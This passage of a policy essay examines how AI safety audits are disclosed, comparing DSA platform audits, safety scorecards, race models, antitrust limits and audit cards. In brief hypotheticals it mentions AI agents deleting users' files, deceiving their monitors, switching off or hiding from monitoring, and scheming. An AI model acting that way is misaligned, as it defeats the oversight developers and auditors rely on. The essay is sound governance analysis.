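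A cautious customer might even favour A. Suppose she starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing *f* failures in *n* trials, she should estimate the rate at (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). On average, she would estimate 5.9% for A and 9.1% for B, because with only 20 trials for B, her estimate stays closer to its starting point of 50%. Much of the unfairness in this example therefore comes from readers who don't know the number of trials or ignore it.

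Under confidential disclosure, neither developer loses customers over the findings. But A almost certainly learns of its fault and has to pay for the repair, while B has a 36% chance of remaining unaware. Customers still see the two as equally safe after A fixes its agent, so A gets no credit for the work.

Under regulator disclosure, an official could see that B had allowed only 20 trials and order another 80, which would make the audits more equal. But the official might instead penalise A for its failures and leave B alone, and outsiders wouldn't know.

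The table extends the example to the other kinds of unfairness.

| Unfairness | Public disclosure | Confidential disclosure | Regulator disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has an audit | A alone gets bad publicity, but outsiders can see that B has published nothing | A avoids bad publicity but pays for the audit and repairs | The regulator can order an audit of B, if the law allows |
| A's audit is deeper | Readers can allow for this if the reports describe the testing | Customers can't see the difference, and B may not know about its own fault | The regulator can order more testing of B, but outsiders can't tell whether it does |
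| The auditors describe the same result differently | Readers can correct for this if they can see the results behind the labels | The public sees neither label, but a large customer comparing private reports may be misled | The regulator can apply one scale, or favour one company unseen |

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The first 19 reports came out in late 2024. They cover matters such as content moderation and advertising, but they are a good test of whether audits of different companies can be compared, because many of the companies had the same legal duties.

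Some auditors didn't reach a conclusion on the most contentious duties. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that the accounting firm EY skipped at Facebook and six that KPMG skipped at TikTok. The European Commission was investigating both platforms, and EY argued that the Commission might have evidence EY hadn't seen. FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached conclusions despite a similar investigation, finding that X had failed to assess and reduce some of the risks its service posed to society.

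*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on its systemic risk duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Four other platforms under investigation, including Facebook and TikTok, received no conclusion. X therefore looked worse than Facebook partly because its auditor was willing to judge it. Holznagel cautions that X may also have complied less, and the audit reports don't separate the two explanations.

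X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second year. BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, and BDO followed that advice. Albert notes that the DSA doesn't require companies to keep the same auditor, and that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But the switch left the public with less information about X than it had the year before.

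Auditors also tested the same duty differently. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's audit of TikTok. One duty was to let users change how the platform chooses what to show them. At YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that users could easily find and change the settings. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period.

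TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted limits in its testing, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this pattern is common, companies with candid auditors will look worse than those with overconfident ones. The comparison covers only four reports, and it relies on their public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain better reasons for the differences. Still, it suggests that hiring the same firm doesn't guarantee the same test, since EY audited three of the four platforms.

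The amount of testing is harder to compare. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) found that EY typically examined 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Deloitte's audit of Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tested one duty on 16 notices. If 5% of a platform's decisions were faulty, a random sample of 25 would include at least one faulty decision about 72% of the time, and a sample of 16 about 56% of the time. Zalando may have had fewer notices to examine, so these figures don't show that its audit was weaker. KPMG gave less detail about its sampling than EY did, and readers can't make even this rough calculation without a sample size.

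Companies also influenced the standards their auditors applied. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY relied on Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, the DSA requires timely decisions on users' complaints, which Meta defined as within 72 hours for Facebook. A platform that set a 24-hour limit and took 48 hours could get a worse report than Facebook despite deciding faster. The Illinois audits, which judge each developer against its own framework, will carry a similar risk.

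KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) shows that auditors labelled the same situation differently. They couldn't fully test a duty concerning outside bodies that settle disputes, because the European Commission hadn't yet published its list of those bodies. Zalando's auditor said it could not give an opinion. Other auditors treated similar duties as outside the audit's scope or gave a positive conclusion. A customer who counted missing opinions would have rated Zalando lower for something it didn't control.

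The inconsistency continued in the second year. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), X received an overall negative opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, although no conclusion on an individual duty was negative. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. KPMG audits some of the platforms it compares, so it isn't neutral, but these differences are visible in the published reports.

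An overall grade can also hide real differences. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of conclusions on individual duties were negative. Counting individual conclusions can mislead too. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, but its auditor judged whole articles of the law at a time. KPMG then applied each article's result to every duty within it, so one negative result could count several times.

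Even one company's reports can be hard to compare over time. The YouTube audit (Google, 2024) has a single category for partial compliance, while the Google Play audit (Google, 2025) puts problems the company had already fixed in a separate category. The newer system is more informative, but a reader comparing the two reports could mistake a change of labels for a change in compliance.

### Differences in redaction

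Companies can also make similar results look different by removing different amounts of text. The clearest example is the risk assessments that platforms write themselves and publish alongside their audits. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found visible redactions in TikTok's and X's first assessments, but few or no marked omissions in most others. He couldn't tell whether the unmarked versions matched what the regulators had received. A company that blacks out a paragraph may therefore look more secretive than one that deletes it without marking the cut.

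The European Commission says that redactions to audit reports and risk assessments should be exceptional, and that a platform must justify each one to the Commission and its national regulator. This is stricter than the Illinois law, which doesn't require anyone to review redactions, but it makes treatment more equal only if the Commission checks the justifications. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission whether it does this and what happens if a platform redacts too much.

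That question arose from a dispute over the Commission's refusal to release one platform's risk assessment. The Commission had presumed that all such reports were confidential and had not considered this one individually. The Ombudsman took the preliminary view that this was maladministration and recommended an individual review aimed at granting the widest possible access. The Commission defended the presumption partly as a way to protect the purpose of the independent audit. A blanket rule treats every company alike, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator treats companies consistently.

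The first two rounds of DSA audits therefore give some support to both sides. Publication didn't make the audits equal, and X's experience suggests that a company can respond to a tough auditor by finding another. But researchers discovered most of these inequalities by reading published reports. If the reports had been confidential, the inequalities would probably still have existed, and fewer people would have been able to object.

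### What public scorecards measure

Public scorecards apply the same criteria to every developer, which appears to solve the problem of unequal audits. The non-profit SaferAI rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores measure written commitments. SaferAI acknowledges that it may underrate a company with strong internal practices and a brief framework, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. For example, xAI had the second-highest score for explaining how its models might cause harm, but released Grok 4 without a model card (similar to a system card) despite committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI also calculates that a company would score 54% if it matched the best commitment any company had made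 on each criterion. A company could raise its score much of the way to 54% by rewriting its framework, without making its models safer.

Rankings also depend on which documents the raters read. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had used a wider range of documents in its previous rating, but stopped partly because companies that publish more could gain an advantage. That change made the comparison fairer, but it also excluded some evidence of what companies do.

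Companies that publish nothing may do best. SaferAI listed six companies that had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It gave them no score, so Cohere looks worse in the table for publishing a weak framework than it would have for publishing none. A scorecard could discourage companies from withholding frameworks by giving a zero to each one that promised a framework and failed to produce it.

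SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. G42's score doesn't prove favouritism, since a company that takes a rater's advice will include what the rater looks for. But rivals could reasonably object if a scorecard began to influence contracts or insurance premiums.

A low score doesn't measure risk, but it is still useful because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it hasn't made. Audits could supply the missing evidence by checking whether companies keep their promises, but only if auditors examined each company in comparable depth.

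### Developers outside the rules

Illinois exempts companies with lower revenue, while the EU's threshold for platform audits depends on the number of users. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that the Commission reaffirmed the 45-million-user threshold in November 2025. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a social network might harm, but a worse guide to the risk that an AI model helps someone build a weapon, because a single user could be enough.

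Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems by capability, as those no more than a year behind the best. This is closer to the risk that matters, but a regulator would need a reliable way to measure how far behind a system is. Brundage and colleagues also want deeper audits for the most advanced developers, which is fair if those developers pose more risk. But the reports will probably contain more faults simply because the auditors looked harder, so customers shouldn't compare the number of faults in audits with different levels of assurance.

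Open-weight developers face a different inequality because anyone can download their models. Thousands of outsiders can test these models without permission, as Gender Shades tested face-analysis products, while a closed developer can limit its auditor to 20 trials. If an open-weight model failed as often as A's and B's agents, someone would almost certainly find out and could publish the result. Publishing audits of closed models would reduce this inequality.

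However, two developers with identical models may pose different risks. A closed developer can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. An open-weight developer may therefore deserve more scrutiny for a dangerous capability, even though outsiders already know more about its model. Downloading the model also reveals little about how the developer trained it, or about more advanced models that it hasn't released.

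Disclosure rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers than domestic ones, but a law that applies to any company selling in a market can cover many of them. TikTok and AliExpress, which have Chinese parent companies, published their audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to KPMG, Temu, which also has a Chinese parent, had not published one by December 2025, and neither had the pornography site XNXX. A regulator can fine a company that sells in its market or restrict its service, but it has less power over a foreign developer whose model people download from someone else's website. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released open-weight models, had neither joined the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework when SaferAI compiled its rating.

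Exempting foreign developers from disclosure would disadvantage domestic ones that have to publish their faults, but exempting every developer would leave customers with less information about all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose audit requirements for government purchases, which could apply to foreign suppliers even if the government had no power to inspect companies overseas. These requirements wouldn't cover private purchases.

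### Audit costs and new competitors

An audit requirement could protect established companies if newcomers couldn't afford it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is 3% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million a year. They estimate that a deeper audit starts at about $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Audit fees take a larger share of a small company's revenue because the work doesn't shrink in proportion to sales.

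A newcomer that trains a model above the Illinois computing threshold has probably spent tens of millions of dollars on computing power, so an audit fee is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The fee matters more to a start-up that adapts someone else's model. A sensible rule would exempt such start-ups or require an audit only of what they changed.

Delay may be a more serious barrier to newcomers than the audit fee. If an audit holds up a release for two months, a large developer can keep selling its existing models, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. The newcomer may also need a large share of its engineers to answer the auditor's questions. Auditors could reduce this burden by starting before the model is finished or by concentrating on the most severe risks.

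Publication could also help newcomers. A hospital may trust a well-known developer without seeing an audit, but it has little reason to trust one it has never heard of. A favorable public report from a respected auditor would let the newcomer compete by offering evidence instead of a reputation. A confidential audit would help less, because the newcomer would have to persuade each customer to read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

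A threshold is therefore easier to justify for expensive audits than for disclosure. Even a small developer could publish, at little cost, whether it had an audit, who carried it out and how much testing the auditor did. Customers would then know which comparisons they could reasonably make.

### Whether early information justifies unequal exposure

Supporters of publication can accept all this and still want to publish now. If A's agent deletes files in 5% of trials, A's customers need to know, even if B's agent does the same and nobody has noticed. Waiting until every developer has an equally thorough audit would protect A's reputation but leave its customers unaware of the risk. Car safety regulators don't usually wait to test every other model before warning the public about a dangerous one.

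This argument is strong when the finding is serious and customers can act on it. It is weaker when the fault is minor or when a ranking looks more precise than it is. Publishing A's failure also doesn't justify leaving B untested. A regulator could then ask B to run the same test, which would make the unfairness temporary.

The main objection is that A may learn to be less open. If it allows only 20 trials the next year, the chance that its auditor finds the failure drops from 99.4% to 64.2%. The public would gain information from one disclosure but learn less from every later audit. X's change of auditor suggests that this danger is real, although one company's decision doesn't show how common the response would be. Requiring a minimum number of trials, or having someone other than the developer choose the auditor, would make this response harder.

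Researchers could settle much of the dispute by having two auditors independently examine the same developer, with the same access, and comparing the results. If the two audits differed about as much as audits of different developers do, published rankings would mostly reflect the choice of auditor. If the audits largely agreed, A and its supporters would have less reason to object to publication.

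An experiment could also test whether customers take into account that some developers are audited more thoroughly than others. Researchers could tell some business buyers only that developer A had five failures and developer B had none, and tell others that the auditors also ran 100 trials on A and 20 on B. If buyers who knew the number of trials preferred B just as strongly, adding that number to a public report wouldn't make it much fairer.

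Researchers could eventually use the Illinois audits to find out whether bad publicity makes developers less open. They would need to record how much testing and access to staff each developer allowed every year, then compare developers that had received damaging reports with similar ones that hadn't. Because there are only a few large developers, the answer might take several years and would still be uncertain. The comparison would be impossible unless auditors reported how much access they had, which the Illinois law doesn't clearly require.

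## What rivals learn from audit findings and how they respond

A developer deciding how much to show an auditor has to consider competitors as well as customers and regulators. Some parts of an audit report could help a competitor build a better model, and others would only help it avoid an accident. Disputes over redaction arise when the same passage does both.

### What a report is worth to a rival

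The table sorts what an auditor might report by its value to a rival and to someone judging risk. The last column lists a suggested version that reveals less.

| Information | Value to a rival | Value in judging risk | What the auditor could publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | High, because the rival could copy them | High if training may have caused the misbehaviour | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |
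| Capability level | High for an unreleased model, low for one on sale | High | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |
| Safeguard design | Moderate, because copying saves research | High | What the safeguard should stop and how often it fails |
| Weaknesses | Moderate, for sales pitches and for checking its own models | High | Severity and progress on repairs |
| Release plans | High, because the rival could time its own launch | Low, unless the schedule cuts testing short | Days of testing, published after release |

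Release plans are the easiest information to withhold, since an auditor can leave out a launch date without weakening most conclusions. Training methods are harder to withhold. If a model learned to deceive its monitors because of how the developer rewarded it, an auditor can't fully explain the finding without describing the reward scheme.

The Hugging Face investigation was a similar case, in which OpenAI treated the agents' written reasoning as intellectual property. A plausible worry is that even a few passages would reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models to reason. AI developers also have reason to guard their models' outputs against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on them. That worry is less plausible here because distillation requires outputs in bulk, and the researchers had quoted only about a hundred passages.

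Trade secret law makes the overlap worse. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. US law can protect even the knowledge that a method fails, since that knowledge would save a competitor from trying it. A developer could therefore argue that an auditor's finding that a safeguard doesn't work is a trade secret, and ask to redact it even though customers badly need it. Legislators could prevent this by allowing trade secret redactions only for the evidence behind a finding.

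### Auditors who work for several developers

An auditor might take what they remember to a rival, and redaction can't prevent that. Reuters described proposals to address this fear by having employees watch embedded evaluators or by barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Having the developer's staff observe an auditor might deter theft, but it would not stop the auditor from remembering confidential information. It would also show the developer which problems the auditor was pursuing, and an engineer is unlikely to criticise her employer while a colleague takes notes. A log of the files the auditor opens would provide much of the same protection without anyone sitting in on interviews.

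A ban on auditors serving two developers would limit how much work the few qualified experts could do. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. At that rate the team could serve three developers a year, or about one every ten months if it had to wait six months between clients. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation that should have ongoing access to developers. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could have continuous access to one developer only by giving up access to all others.

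The ban would also make audits less comparable, because no auditor could examine two developers' monitoring in the same month by the same method. A narrower rule would apply only to individuals who had seen training methods or plans for unreleased models. An auditing organisation could then send separate teams to rival developers if it had enough qualified people, which small non-profits may not have.

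Some of what auditors learn at one developer should reach others. For example, an auditor who sees one company catch a dangerous failure with a simple check should be able to tell the next company to run the same check. The first company loses a small advantage, but the public is safer. Contracts could list such safety lessons as exceptions to the auditor's duty of confidentiality.

### How knowledge of a rival's capability affects a race

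So far, leaks have harmed the company that loses the secret. Information about capability could also harm everyone else if it leads developers to take fewer precautions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

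Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, whose capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level *s* to half that capability. The stronger team sets *s* to 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team can drop all precautions and score 1.2. The stronger team must then cut *s* to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

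Public information about capabilities lowers risk when the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2, the stronger team can take every precaution and still win. If it didn't know how weak its rival was, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run a 10% risk.

The model also covers teams that don't even know their own capability. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which is an increase of ε/*n* overall. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

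Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1. A higher *μ* means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 2 | *μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 30% |

These percentages are useful for comparing the rows but don't measure the actual risk from AI. The ranking also depends on enmity. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own, so publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

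In this model, keeping capability findings from rivals wouldn't remove the whole problem. Even a confidential audit can raise the danger, because a team that learns its own capability moves from the first row to the second.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, if two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

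e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and over 99% when it is 50. As *m* becomes very large, the result approaches the earlier model's.

In the model, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is high, meaning that luck matters less. In the main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two once *m* rises above 6. As *m* falls, a team gains less by cutting corners, so two teams that know they are close both become more careful. Under private information, much of the risk comes from weak teams gambling because they expect to be behind, and these teams change their behaviour more slowly.

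Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example of each effect. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed the race. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race. The Americans learned from the launch that a close rival had beaten them, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. Because these examples were chosen to fit the model, they illustrate it but don't test it.

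It is hard to say how decisive a small lead is in the race between AI developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to be decisive when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes most new AI models. But a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it, so a small lead doesn't settle the contest as it does in the researchers' theoretical model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This fits frontier AI, where any developer's agents can escape from a test.

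These models probably matter for audits only when the audited system is unreleased. Anyone can measure the capability of a system on sale, so rivals learn little about it from an audit that they couldn't find out themselves. A report that a developer is using a much stronger system internally would give rivals new information, and it might make a close competitor hurry. To avoid this, the auditor could tell a regulator at once and publish the capability result when the system is released, but until then the public would know less about a system that could already cause harm.

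### How news about safety differs

In both models, teams learn about capability and work out how careful their rivals will be. An audit can reveal directly how careful a rival is, and developers could respond in opposite ways.

Bad news about a rival's safety could make a developer less careful. Suppose *e* is 0.5, so that a rival's win is worth half as much to the developer as its own win at the same safety level. If both have a safety level of 0.8, winning is worth 0.8 to the developer and losing is worth 0.4, a difference of 0.4. If an audit shows that the rival's level is only 0.4, losing is worth 0.2 and the difference rises to 0.6. A developer that considers itself the responsible one then has more reason to reduce its own safety precautions to win.

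Customers could reverse this by rewarding proven safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reward that offset half the disadvantage precautions create in the race would have the same effect as doubling *μ*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* initially 1, it would cut the risk under public information from 67% to 42%. If the reward more than offset the disadvantage, precautions would help a developer win and every team would choose complete safety.

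Customers are more likely to pay for safety when they bear the risk themselves, so publishing how often AI agents mistakenly delete users' files could lead developers to compete to prevent it. When most of the harm would fall on other people, a developer that learns a rival has weak safeguards may decide it is spending too much on its own safeguards, unless a regulator sets a minimum standard.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

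The best example of rivals exchanging safety findings dates from August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the usual safeguards around their models so these would not interfere with the tests. They published the results on the same day in separate posts.

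Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. It saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when a user wanted help with something harmful. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were generally good at choosing which instructions to follow when instructions conflicted, and at recognising their own uncertainty. They did less well at resisting jailbreaks. On tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, they did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

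Each company got an outside opinion from people who build similar systems, and learned how its models handled tests it hadn't designed. Neither company needed the other's training methods or release plans to run the tests. Anthropic also published a result that favoured a competitor, which a company interested only in sales would have withheld.

The exercise carried fairly little risk for either company, however, because the models were already on sale, and by the time the results appeared each company had released a newer model that it said was improved. PYMNTS doesn't report whether the tests led to any of the improvements. Two companies that volunteer to compare older products may also behave differently when an auditor finds a serious fault in an unreleased one.

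### When publication helps companies coordinate

The race models treat competition as a source of danger, but competition authorities tend to see it as protection. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that view from Europe's top antitrust enforcer. The authorities worry that companies will stop competing if they know too much about one another.

A Danish experiment with the price of concrete shows how this can happen even when the government publishes the information to help customers. Concrete producers had list prices but gave many customers secret discounts, averaging 25% to 31%. In October 1993 the Competition Council, the country's antitrust authority, decided to publish what customers of 18 plants actually paid for two grades of ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would shop around.

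Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the two grades instead rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. Companies' prices also moved closer together around Aarhus. The Council stopped publishing in 1996.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price increases. Demand for concrete recovered in 1994, but production stayed below its 1991 level. Plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher, so a shortage was unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement got cheaper. The increases were largest around Aarhus, where the published prices covered nearly all the local competitors, and smaller in Copenhagen, where they covered only half the plants. This is good evidence that publishing the prices caused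 the increases, although it comes from one industry over a short period.

This is probably because a seller can use a secret discount to win a customer without provoking other sellers. Once competitors can see the discount, they will match it, so the seller has little reason to offer it. The Council published prices about three months late, which evidently wasn't long enough to prevent this effect.

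A customer knows about its own discount even if nobody else does, but it usually can't see whether a developer has better safeguards. Publishing safety findings can therefore create competition over safety, whereas publishing prices in Denmark weakened competition over price. Audit findings are also irregular and hard to compare, so they are a poor way to monitor a rival closely.

The resemblance is stronger for numbers that developers could easily match. If reports showed that every company tested new models for about two weeks, a company that had been testing for six might cut back, confident that nobody would do more. Developers could also use regular reports of testing time to check that everyone kept to an unspoken agreement to delay releases. Such delays might be good for safety, but customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies could use the same arrangement to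 protect their profits.

### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain competition. A developer that publishes its own audit because Illinois requires it isn't making an agreement with its competitors, so the antitrust risk should be small. The risk grows if developers agree among themselves on what to share, or if an auditor passes private information between them.

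An exchange of information between competitors can be unlawful even if it goes through an intermediary. The US Department of Justice accused Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors, of circulating sensitive information that helped the processors raise prices and reduce output. The case recently settled, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) says that two federal appeals courts have asked whether pricing software pools competitors' non-public data. If the software uses each client's data separately, the claim fails. By analogy, an auditor that reports to each developer on its own systems faces less antitrust risk than one that tells developer A when developer B plans to launch.

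Mayer Brown notes that under EU law, the European Commission can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Companies can defend cooperation that benefits consumers, but they have to show that the benefits justify restricting competition. In Britain, the competition authority is investigating whether large hotel chains shared information through a common data provider.

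American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI, as quoted in American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, including on information sharing.

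The closest existing model is a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that reports of model vulnerabilities and incidents resemble such information. Discussions of capabilities, release dates and training investment carry more antitrust risk. These are also among the things rivals would most like to know, so an auditor who leaves them out of shared reports both protects trade secrets and reduces that risk.

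In September, a public argument broke out over whether developers need more than guidance. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

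Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked. He also said the administration was considering whether to extend the cybersecurity guidance to AI.

Supporters of an exemption reply that legal caution prevents useful work. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, adds that official advice on a proposed collaboration often takes months, and that federal guidance wouldn't stop private or state lawsuits. That last concern is realistic, since The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition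 Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new suit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow AI development.

The August 2025 tests took place after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, so legal uncertainty doesn't prevent all cooperation. It is harder to know how many exchanges company lawyers stopped privately.

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in July. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about listed security risks, including threats to critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human oversight. They would have to prove they acted almost entirely for that purpose. Recipients would need controls on how they use the information, and the bill wouldn't protect exchanges of price or cost information. Just Security's contributors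 favour the bill and belong to a group that advised its sponsors.

An auditor's finding that agents could hide from their developer's monitoring would probably qualify. A finding that a developer had skipped a step in its own safety policy might not, unless the omission created one of the listed risks. A rival that used a shared finding in a sales pitch would lose the exemption, so the bill would encourage developers to fix problems privately rather than use findings to compete for customers.

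The bill would also let developers agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. It would keep these notices from the public, so customers might not learn that a product was late because its maker had agreed to delay it. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase security risks overall.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned against letting safety benefits excuse harm to competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would be dangerous. The precedent is a serious obstacle to an agreement among developers to slow down, but a much smaller one to an auditor who publishes each developer's faults separately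 and leaves rival developers to decide how to respond.

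## Proposed institutions for deciding what is disclosed

Antitrust law limits what developers may tell one another, but the developer mostly decides what the public may read about an audit, through its contract with the auditor. From 2028, it will also be able to do this through the redactions that Illinois allows. Researchers have proposed giving parts of the decision to the auditor or a neutral outsider, or setting a fixed deadline for disclosure. To compare these proposals, suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them, and the developer would prefer to keep this secret.

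### A standard public summary

The simplest proposal, from *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is for auditors to publish a short form describing how they worked, either as a separate document or inside a system card. The form has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout, and say when the result expires, for example after substantial retraining.

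In the monitoring case, the card would state how long the auditors spent at the company, which logs they could not read, and that their conclusion no longer holds if the developer replaces the monitor. It would also have shown that, of the two developers with the same failure rate, one had allowed 100 trials and the other only 20.

Reports have rarely contained this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of the card. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for their access and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. None gave an expiry condition. Many of the reports came from the developers themselves. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and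 explaining why. Only two of 21 governance frameworks asked for details of access.

The template doesn't settle who releases the card. Staufer and colleagues also left open who should receive it and suggested redacting sensitive entries, so a developer with the usual contract could delete the line about access. The form therefore works best if the contract gives the auditor an unconditional right to publish it, which Apollo's terms with OpenAI come close to doing. An auditor could also fill every box with uninformative phrases, and a team that has only four days with a model may not want to spend one of them filling in the form.

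### A register of audits begun

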